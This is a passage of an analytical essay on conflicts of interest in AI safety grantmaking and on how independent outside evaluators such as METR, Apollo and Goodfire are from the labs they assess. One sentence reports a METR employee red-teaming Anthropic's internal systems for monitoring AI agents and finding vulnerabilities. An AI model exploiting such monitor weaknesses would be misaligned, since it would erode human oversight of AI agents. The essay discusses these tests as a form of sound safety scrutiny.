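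Habryka replied that general language was often a way to avoid accountability. He said he had seen conflicts of interest lead to abuses of power in effective altruism and elsewhere, and that more than half of these cases arose from romantic relationships that the organisations' high-level policies had failed to deal with. Larks added that a disclosure had served its purpose if some donors decided not to give after reading it. Stefan Schubert disagreed, saying that this would depend on the disclosure's content.

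Much of this disagreement goes away if a fund publishes its policy but not the details of its managers' relationships. It can state that managers must not vote on grants to their sexual partners and still keep everyone's sexual history private. Habryka's experience is a good reason for a concrete policy, but it does not show that donors need to know the details of each case. To decide how far to trust a recommendation, a donor mainly needs to know whether a close tie existed and whether the manager with that tie took part in the decision. Knowing that the two people used to date rather than share a house would rarely change how much the donor gives.

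Journalists face a similar problem, since readers also rely on reporters who may know the people they cover well. Transformer, an online publication that covers AI, sets rules for this in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. A reporter with a significant conflict, such as a spouse who works for an AI company, may not cover that company directly, but may write about the wider industry or the company's competitors if the article discloses the conflict. Transformer discloses only romantic and financial relationships and expressly excludes friendships. It also promises to disclose its relationship with its funders, chiefly Coefficient Giving, when it reports on them.

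Under similar rules, a grant investigator whose husband worked for a safety nonprofit would pass its application to a colleague. She could still assess a rival nonprofit, but the public entry for that grant would mention her marriage. If her close friends or housemates applied, the funder would not have to disclose the relationship, so the rules would be stricter than the Long-Term Future Fund's draft in some cases and looser in others. Recusal is probably harder for a funder than for a newspaper, because an editor can usually find another reporter more easily than a small fund can find another expert in a narrow field. But donors have at least as much reason as readers to want disclosure, because readers can compare a biased article with coverage elsewhere, while donors cannot compare a funded project with the proposals the fund rejected.

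### Middle courses

A funder could publish the category of a tie without names, for example by adding "one reviewer has a close personal relationship with the applicant and did not vote" to its description of a grant. This would give strangers the information they need without identifying the reviewer. But people in the same social circle could often guess who it was, especially if the fund had only five managers and the note specified a shared house. A broad category such as "close personal relationship" protects people better than a precise one.

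MichaelStJules suggested letting applicants request a particular manager's recusal, either when they applied or after they saw what the fund proposed to publish. Because the draft kept recusals private, the manager's tie to the applicant would stay private too. Habryka was open to this, and thought a grantee who objected to the fund's final write-up could ask for different wording or a new vote without the manager. But an applicant who requests a recusal might lose her best-informed supporter, and someone who badly needs the grant may not want to cause trouble.

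Hamish Hobbs proposed a private register, based on a practice in the Australian Public Service. Staff would report any relationship that a reasonable person could think had influenced a decision. A third party inside the organisation would choose a remedy, often in a single exchange of emails, and keep a formal record in case a concern arose later. Hobbs's test was whether the customers of an average pub would find the arrangement legitimate or fishy. Donors would still have to trust the person who kept the register, but an investigator could later check what the funder had known.

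Habryka had himself raised the idea of a small outside board for difficult cases, but he worried that boards tend to spread responsibility until nobody really has any. HowieL thought a board could help even with very little time, because it would mainly serve to prevent huge errors. Gooen warned that respected people might not want to lend their names to rules as lax as the draft's.

The *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* leaves recusals unannounced by default, but allows an announcement when silence could create the appearance of a large conflict. A funder could likewise announce recusals on its most sensitive grants, such as one to an organisation founded by a senior employee's spouse, without publishing every friendship.

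Publishing totals would reveal less about individuals. The criticism thread suggested publishing the share of funding in each area that went to organisations whose leaders had current or past intimate relationships with Open Philanthropy's grantmakers. A share of money can mislead, though, if one grant is very large. In Rice's table, grants with a disclosed tie of any kind made up 83% of the money for AI risk, but only 46% when OpenAI is excluded. The number of grants should therefore appear beside the amount.

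Yearly counts would be even more useful if they included rejected applications. Habryka did not plan to write conflict statements for these, because the fund did not reveal who had applied. He regretted that this left many decisions without accountability. Readers of a public grant list cannot see, for instance, that a manager voted down a rival or a former friend. MichaelStJules proposed giving rejected applicants a short explanation that they could share and that included any conflicts.

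Suppose a fund reported that it received 400 applications in a year, 60 of them from people with a disclosed tie to a reviewer. It approved 24 of the 60 and 68 of the other 340, so applicants with ties succeeded twice as often (40% against 20%). This alone would not prove favouritism, as the earlier worked example showed. But if the fund also reported how often the connected reviewer had withdrawn, donors could ask whether the gap was smaller in those cases. A fund with three or four such applications a year might have to combine figures from several years to keep the applicants from being identified.

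## The case for spreading decisions over more funders and reviewers

Recusal and disclosure are meant to make one funder's decisions fairer. Some people think it matters more to keep any single circle from controlling the money than to police individual ties. If nobody at one fund has heard of an applicant, or her former boss works there and dislikes her, she can try a second fund whose staff know different people, so one fund's biased reviewers don't decide whether she gets to work in the field. This does not work well while one funder provides most of the money, as Coefficient Giving did in 2025, so people who hold this view want more funders, or at least more people with their own budgets inside each one.

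### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its decisions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a grant process called the S-Process, which gives several people separate shares of the money to allocate instead of asking a committee to agree. A standing group of 30 to 40 "speculators" gives the small advances that normally let an application into a round. According to SFF, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received an advance.

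The recommenders estimate how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. Jaan Tallinn, who has also invested in AI companies, sets the recommenders' budgets through figures he enters for them. Software then goes through the recommenders in turn, giving $1,000 from each one's budget to the applicant where that recommender thinks it would do the most good at that point. This repeats until the budgets run out, and Tallinn then makes any final adjustments.

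In a simplified example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $30,000 to allocate between two applicants, North and South. They allocate $10,000 per turn. The table gives the value each recommender puts on the next $10,000.

| Applicant already has | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's value for North | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana's value for South | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
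| Ben's value for North | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's value for South | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Ana goes first and funds North (10 against 7). Ben funds South (9 against 3, since North already has $10,000). They make the same choices on their other turns, so each applicant ends up with $30,000. North gets funded despite Ben's low opinion of it, because Ana's support is enough.

Now suppose Ana is a close friend of North's founder, so she can't fund it. She and Ben each give their first $10,000 to South. Ana's second $10,000 brings South to $30,000, and Ben values another $10,000 there at only 3, compared with 4 for the first $10,000 at North. He therefore uses his last two turns to give North $20,000. Without being asked, he has replaced most of the money North lost. If he had thought North worthless, it would have received nothing.

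SFF used a rule like this in its 2021 round. Recommenders declared their conflicts after looking through the applications, and the group voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund that applicant. One recommender stepped aside from two applicants. He agreed that he had to in one case but was unsure about the other, and he believed his recusal had cost that second applicant a decent amount of money. Still, Habryka's objection that recusal leaves nobody to support a good project is weaker here than at the Long-Term Future Fund, because the remaining recommenders do not have to outvote anyone to fund it.

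The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 results include a possible example. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of six recommenders on SFF's main track, which gave MIRI $46,000 of the $14.97 million it directed. The three recommenders on a separate "freedom" track gave MIRI $1.56 million of their $13.99 million. This is roughly what one would expect if Soares recused himself and recommenders on the other track funded MIRI instead. But SFF did not list recusals in its announcement, and the main-track recommenders may have preferred other projects.

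A recommender who overrates a friend can misspend only their own share of the money, unless they also persuade the others. But the shares can be very unequal. SFF expected the freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed 41% of the whole round, and one of its three recommenders was anonymous.

Of the 88 recommendations on the published list, 33 received money from only one of the three tracks. This suggests that different groups pick different applicants, although a track may also pass over an applicant because another has already funded it. The "fairness" track was the only one to support a responsible AI lab at Cornell University, the AI & Democracy Foundation and a research collaboration at Berkeley. That track directed $1.8 million, about 5% of the total.

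The process can also fund projects that other recommenders think are bad, because one enthusiastic recommender is enough. At least two recommenders publicly disowned the $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which helps run the process, can decline to facilitate a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good. In 2026 it started asking nine organisations for advice on such cases (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, 2026). They gave opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants.

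For the panel, SFC chose organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, and especially wanted ones active in the same area as the grant. Such organisations know the risks well, but they may compete with the applicant for money. Three of the four that agreed to be named (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were on SFF's 2025 list of recipients. The other five are anonymous, and SFC keeps individual opinions confidential. The opinions are not binding. SFC at first told recommenders that the panel could veto grants, but later called that statement a miscommunication. An applicant could still lose a grant partly because of a rival's advice and never learn who gave it.

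### Regranting

In regranting, a donor divides money among individuals called regrantors, who each choose their own grants. The FTX Future Fund pioneered this model and considered it the most promising of those it tried in 2022, according to Manifund, a funding website that has run its own AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023. A Manifund grant usually begins with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient. Staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with Manifund's mission. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* expected the process after that conversation to take less than two weeks for most grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total.

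Manifund relies heavily on public disclosure. It publishes each grant's regrantor, recipient, amount and rationale, and some regrantors also disclose their ties, so readers can take these into account. For instance, Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that Habryka runs, and mentioned that her employer had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Manifund suggests seeking funding elsewhere, including from SFF, for grants unsuited to publication, so the most sensitive cases may not appear on its site.

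Manifund sometimes prefers that regrantors fund people they know. It described a grant by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger to MATS, a large mentoring programme, as less exciting than his grants to the researchers he mentored there. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* argues that the programme was already visible to big funders and his mentees were not. An NIH panel would have made Hubinger leave the room while it discussed any of those mentees. But a mentor's knowledge probably gives him the greatest advantage in judging people at the start of their careers, and if he overlooks someone better, other regrantors can fund that person from their own budgets.

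That second point depends on how much the regrantors differ from one another. Many of the 2025 regrantors had earlier received money through Manifund, which Manifund noted with approval. Doing well with a grant shows some ability, but a programme that recruits past grantees will tend to keep drawing on the same network.

### Open calls and outside reviewers

Funders can also invite applications from anyone. In July 2026 the platform grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round with Manifund in which individuals could apply without a legal entity (*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, 2026). FAR.AI, by contrast, said it could consider only researchers whom experts had nominated, because it had too few people to evaluate applications. Its grant programme gave more people a say over grants, but the $12 million it ran on still came from Open Philanthropy.

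An open call does not help strangers much if reviewers still look for familiar names. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and four-time SFF recommender, wrote that he had well over 100 applications and could investigate only a few in any depth. He felt most confident when he had one signal that was very hard to fake, such as an accomplishment he could check or someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it. He tried to correct for the advantage this gave insiders but thought he had probably not done enough. He still urged outsiders to apply, since applying takes little effort compared with what they might get.

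A funder can have outside experts judge proposals instead of relying on friends, provided it can find people who understand the work. Government programmes such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project can be more independent, because they can draw on public money and their officials do not owe their jobs to a private donor. But they still need specialists in AI alignment to read the proposals, and in a small field those specialists will often know the applicants.

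The obvious test of all these methods is to count the successful applicants who had no earlier connection to their funders. Neither SFF's 2025 results nor Manifund's list of grants includes this number. SFF could collect it by asking each recommender and speculator to mark every applicant they had met before the round.

### When many reviewers share one opinion

A good applicant might have a 30% chance of success at each of five funders. If the funders judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts her is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five follow the same adviser's recommendation, her chance is still 30%, and applying to the other four doesn't improve it.

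Having more independent funders gives bad projects, as well as good ones, more chances to get money. If each of five independent funders has a 5% chance of funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 23%, compared with 5% if they all follow the same adviser. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, because when any one of several people can act alone, the most mistaken of them may decide what happens. This is a reason for SFC to keep its right to refuse.

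Shared opinions also weaken a panel that averages its members' ratings. Suppose the reviewers' errors are equally large, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *r*. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. If each reviewer's error has variance *v*, the average of *k* ratings has an error variance of

*v* × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With unrelated errors this would be *v* / *k*. So the panel is worth only *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers:

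| Correlation between errors | 2 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 12 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A correlation of 0.5 between reviewers' errors could arise if half the variance of each reviewer's error came from something they all shared, such as a mutual friend's praise. The average score of twelve such reviewers would be less accurate than that of two independent ones, and adding a thousand more would not close the gap. The funder would do better to replace one reviewer with someone from a different circle than to add more from the same one.

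Nobody seems to know how strong the correlation is in AI safety grantmaking, but people in the field describe how it arises. In August 2023 Hubinger recommended a new research group called Timaeus on Manifund. Two other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, then added money based on his endorsement, according to *Why self fund your regranting*. Manifund thought public comments from Hubinger and Kidd had probably also helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. After merging with another organisation, Timaeus won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *Regranting in 2026* presents this as evidence that early regrants can find big successes.

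Three funders' support for Timaeus is not the same as three independent judgments, though later funders had more of the group's work to judge, and Hubinger may have spotted its promise before anyone else could. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, another regrantor similarly took it as evidence of his good judgment that other regrantors had deferred to his reasoning and that most projects he funded first later raised significant money elsewhere. But the projects could have raised that money because he had backed them, rather than because they were good.

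Seven of the eight projects that received the most from regrantors in Manifund's 2025 programme had more than one backer. In February 2026, five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, a research group. They may have reached the same view independently, or the first grants may have prompted the rest.

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, lets any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year join, see the same applications and choose which evaluators to follow. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) gives an expected total of about $20 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million, so most of the money was to come from the donors behind SFF and Coefficient Giving. At least three of the seven evaluators confirmed for that round, including Habryka, had also been SFF recommenders.

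One application now reaches many donors, which should help people who do not know whom to ask. Donors can bring their own evaluators, and nobody can veto another donor's grant. But the platform encourages evaluators to share their assessments with all the donors and with one another, so if one respected evaluator forms a bad impression of an applicant, everyone else may read about it.

Habryka argued in comments on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* that a foundation's staff share a reputation and so tend to protect one another in front of the donor, whereas evaluators with different worldviews will criticise each other's recommendations. This criticism could expose favouritism that a colleague would politely ignore. It works best if the evaluators form their first opinions alone. SFF already keeps each recommender's initial and final figures, so it could calculate how closely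 the recommenders agreed before they talked and publish the result without naming anyone.

### The cost in time and expertise

SFF tells its recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. In 2026 they had around 200 applications, up from about 120 a year earlier. That leaves about nine minutes for each application, and less after several long meetings. One recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the work took far longer than 30 hours, that many colleagues lacked experience or information about grantmaking, and that he probably had not read a single application in full. He guessed that the resulting grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. The organisers replied that recommenders only had to skim most applications and form opinions on 50, with the closer reading divided among them.

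Mowshowitz thought the criticisms were valid but was still positive about SFF overall. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026), he worried more about new donors giving their money to cautious regranting organisations that all make the same mistakes.

A permanent foundation also retains more knowledge from year to year. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that a foundation can assign one person to follow a grantee over the years, promise future support and attach conditions to a grant. A commenter added that a foundation can decide that a project should exist and look for someone to run it, which is hard for a person hired for three months. Another commenter replied that three to six recommenders usually return each year, and that SFC's staff and the speculators also carry knowledge over.

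The process is also slow. Applicants to SFF's main round wait about five months after the deadline for a decision, although speculators approved more than $8 million in faster grants in April and May 2026. Lightcone Commons aims to decide within two months of each deadline. It uses two-fifths of its usual 5% fee to pay the evaluators.

Lack of time can undo much of the benefit of having more reviewers. A reviewer with nine minutes for a stranger's proposal will rely on what they already know, which is often who vouches for the applicant. Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators skip applications outside their areas, which gives them more time for the rest. In a narrow field, however, this could leave only one evaluator who understands an applicant's work, and that evaluator may be the applicant's friend.

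## The case that shared ties weaken outside scrutiny of AI companies

Having more funders helps less if they all belong to the same circle as the AI companies. Some AI safety grants pay for evaluators, outside organisations that test a frontier lab's models or review its safety practices. Critics argue that evaluators' funders, their staff and the people they evaluate often share friends, employers and sources of wealth. They fear that evaluators funded to check the labs will depend on the labs.

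A funder's conflict-of-interest policy normally covers ties between the funder and the applicant, so it misses ties between the applicant and the lab it evaluates. Suppose an evaluator applies for $5 million, and the grant investigator has no conflict to report because she has never met anyone who works there. The evaluator's director may still have once shared a house with the lab's head of safety, and several of his staff may hope to work at the lab one day. These ties can affect the results even if nobody lies. When a test result is ambiguous, the director may accept his friend's explanation where he would have pressed a stranger for more data.

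### METR and its access to Anthropic

The argument is mostly about METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. METR started as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have. He suggested METR as one such evaluator and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirmed that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The team's six members got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes'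 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators would see the private information and tell the public what they concluded. Readers who cannot see the evidence must rely on the evaluators' judgment, so they have good reason to ask how independent those evaluators are.

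### Friends, funding and free tokens

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) said flatly that it was not. The essay's most serious objection concerned personal ties. METR had disclosed in a report that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It had also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some lab employees. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought METR had understated the problem. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would generally count as conflicted, and that the accountant's bosses should have no such history with the client's bosses either.

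METR's disclosure proves that ties exist, but it doesn't show whether the staff concerned assess their friends' employers or whether a friendship has ever changed a finding. METR promises on its website to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would be a fairly cheap way to settle some of the argument, because the firm could report how many members of METR's Anthropic team had close friends at the company without naming them.

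The claims about money are weaker. METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations made or directed by frontier lab employees. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They also include pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, so METR does receive money through the networks described above. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million.

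Gyges argued that METR still received money indirectly from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders had invested in Anthropic. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that RAND would pass the money to METR, but admitted having no proof. METR's list of supporters names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so the list does not show whether METR received the grant.

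The suspicion rests partly on Gyges's guess that the programme's terms left very few plausible recipients. But few organisations do this kind of work, so any RAND programme to fund it would probably have few plausible recipients. $10 million is also only about a seventh of what METR raised in those six months, so METR would notice the loss of such a grant but could probably survive it.

Bass (2026) made a more sweeping allegation in a post on X. He wrote that METR depended on Anthropic's share price, because Good Ventures held a large amount of the shares and overwhelmingly funded METR's whole network. He concluded that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll". Taken literally, that contradicts METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies. Some of METR's donors may well grow richer when Anthropic does, but Bass would need to show how much of METR's budget comes from them.

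Some critics of these networks distrust AI regulation itself. Bass believes that Anthropic and its allies exaggerate the danger from AI and hope to control the rules that follow. Gyges started from many of the same facts but objected that METR's role was no substitute for regulation that governments impose and companies cannot opt out of. Their politics are a reason to check their facts carefully, but readers who reject both conclusions still need to know who pays METR.

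METR accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Gyges estimated that they were worth millions of dollars. An evaluator cannot test a model without using it, so free tokens for testing Anthropic's model are much like the office that a company lends its auditors. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. Those are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them. METR could publish the value of the tokens it gets from each company, or pay for the ones it uses for its own work.

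Gyges also doubted that METR, with about 35 employees, could monitor a company with thousands. METR's November report on Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team of that size can study a well-defined question, but it could easily miss something that nobody at the company mentioned.

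Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges put the least weight on this point, but it may deserve more. METR can replace a donor, but it cannot get Anthropic's internal data from anyone else. An evaluator can therefore depend heavily on a lab without receiving any money from it.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR has criticised Anthropic in public several times. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were not detailed enough. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated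 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Criticism from an evaluator who is friendly with a lab should worry readers more than the same criticism from a stranger, and praise should reassure them less. Suppose 80% of labs' safety reports are sound. A detached evaluator endorses 95% of the sound reports and 20% of the unsound ones, while a friendly evaluator endorses 99% and 60%, respectively.

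Out of 100 reports, the friendly evaluator endorses about 79 of the 80 sound ones and 12 of the 20 unsound ones. A report with its endorsement is therefore sound in 79 cases out of 91, or 87%. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Chance that the report is sound | Detached evaluator | Friendly evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| After an endorsement | 95% | 87% |
| After a criticism | 20% | 9% |

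METR's criticisms of Anthropic are useful evidence even if METR's staff have many friends at the company. Those friendships matter more when METR agrees with Anthropic, as it did that the risk of catastrophe was low. The figures in the example are invented, and METR's record suggests that it is less lenient than the friendly evaluator described there. But concluding that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model would test METR's independence more than complaining about a survey.

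Readers also need to know whether the lab could have stopped publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can matter, because an evaluator who knows about it may soften a draft in advance. The reviewers had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced the new form of access, and they expected different terms in future.

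The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can see this uncertainty but cannot fully check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

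OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR and three other evaluators. One, Apollo Research, planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm.

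This last rule limits what an evaluator gains from having friends at the lab. Something an engineer mentions over dinner might tell the evaluator where to look, but Apollo could not publish it on the engineer's word alone. Mowshowitz called the four evaluators good choices and welcomed the agreements, but thought the agreements fell short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access.

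### The evaluators' own standard

METR and eleven other organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which tries to make outside evaluations more rigorous and credible. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred people and organisations, calls for evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. It also says that frontier labs should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. The condition about other business also matters for firms far outside the AI safety world. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and a large consulting firm may have many commercial reasons to please a lab even if it has few personal ties there.

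In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of the forum's members were not independent in any sense the public would accept. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for their inspectors. He was criticising the structure, not anyone's motives, and he cared about public trust as well as actual bias. The comparison is a good test of how the arrangement looks, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular evaluation was wrong, which he did not try to show.

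People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, which is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. He was not reassured. In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compared the standard with the rules of medical and scientific journals and listed what he considered loopholes.

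The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or has an offer to join it can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Bak-Coleman gave METR's November assessment as an example. He wrote that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. His link leads to METR's own process disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks although the checklist did not require it. Even with disclosure, readers would want to know which parts of the assessment that person worked on after the talks began, because an evaluator who hopes for a job offer has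 something to lose by annoying the company.

He also thinks the rules on family and friends have gaps. AEF-1 mentions shares that a spouse or partner holds directly. In his hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal this. The US tax rules on self-dealing also leave out siblings.

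Bak-Coleman also objected that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. In his example, the brother and sister's father invests in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. The brother worries that the company will never invite him back if his report is less than glowing.

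An evaluator may also have ties to a rival of the company it evaluates. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly rule out control by a competitor. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is one of OpenAI's four evaluators, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledged that no public information shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Mowshowitz cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may therefore have had reasons to please both companies, though refusing that much money is some evidence that it values its independence.

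AEF-1 does require evaluators to clearly disclose any relevant potential conflict, so an honest evaluator could report a job offer, a sister's shares or a close friendship. Specific questions are still useful, because some people believe that their own situation is not a conflict. Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The forum could change "simultaneously" to "now, in the past four years or under discussion" and add siblings and close friends to the list. Donors' shareholdings would be harder to cover, since an evaluator may not know what its donors own.

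### Moves between funders, evaluators and labs

Critics also point to people who have worked in all three kinds of organisation. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. He was also a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another of the evaluators OpenAI chose.

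According to Gyges, several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent posts at Coefficient Giving. METR's staff list includes at least one such person, Ajeya Cotra, who previously worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. People have also moved from the funder to the labs. Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help shape the character of its model Claude. Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic ten months earlier.

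Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR. Bak-Coleman complained that when METR evaluated OpenAI and other companies, its checklist did not mention Cunningham's earlier job. METR's report on that evaluation, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), says the companies allowed more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. A former employee knows where a company keeps its records and which official explanations its own staff doubt, but may also have friends or shares there, or bear a grudge. Readers can allow for these possible biases only if the evaluator tells them about the job.

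Someone who hopes to move to an AI company has a reason to judge such companies gently, and so does a manager who wants good relations with companies that might hire her staff. This pressure could exist even if nobody discussed a job during an evaluation, and disclosure would not reveal it because there would be no offer to disclose.

The effect is less direct when a funder's employee leaves for a lab. His former colleagues may later decide whether to fund an evaluator that plans to criticise his new employer, and perhaps they trust his account of the company. They may have no ties to the evaluator, so a policy that covers only ties to applicants could miss the problem.

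Funders could address part of this through grant terms. A grant to an evaluator could require its staff to stop working on a company as soon as they discuss a job there, and to wait a year after an evaluation before joining. The main drawback is that recruitment would be harder. METR lists 25 technical staff, and some good researchers might refuse a nonprofit job that closed off better-paid work for a year. A ban on discussing jobs during an evaluation would hurt recruitment much less and would have covered the talks with Anthropic that Bak-Coleman described.

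### How far financial auditors are a good comparison

US rules for the auditors of listed companies are much stricter than AEF-1. Members of an audit team, their spouses and their dependants cannot own shares in the client. Team members' parents and siblings cannot hold jobs there that influence the accounts. If a team member becomes the client's finance chief, the audit firm generally has to wait a year before auditing that company again.

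The rules don't define friendship in detail, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces them, has acted against friendships that became too close. In 2016 Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle two cases, one over a partner's close friendship with a client's finance chief and the other over a different partner's romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. Gyges was right that regulators can treat such ties as a breach.

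These specific rules rest on a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would believe that the auditor could be impartial. METR's conflict policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, has a similar test. Staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. METR applies this test to itself, whereas an audit firm that judges its own impartiality too generously may have to defend that judgment to a regulator.

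In some respects METR compares well with an audit firm. It takes no money from the labs, while audit clients pay their auditors, often for many years. Auditors don't publish most of their evidence either, so Anthropic's redactions are less unusual than they may appear. But investors have other reasons to trust an audit. The law requires listed companies to have one, and regulators inspect audit firms. An auditor who approves false accounts can face lawsuits and penalties, whereas METR would mainly lose its reputation if it wrongly reassured the public.

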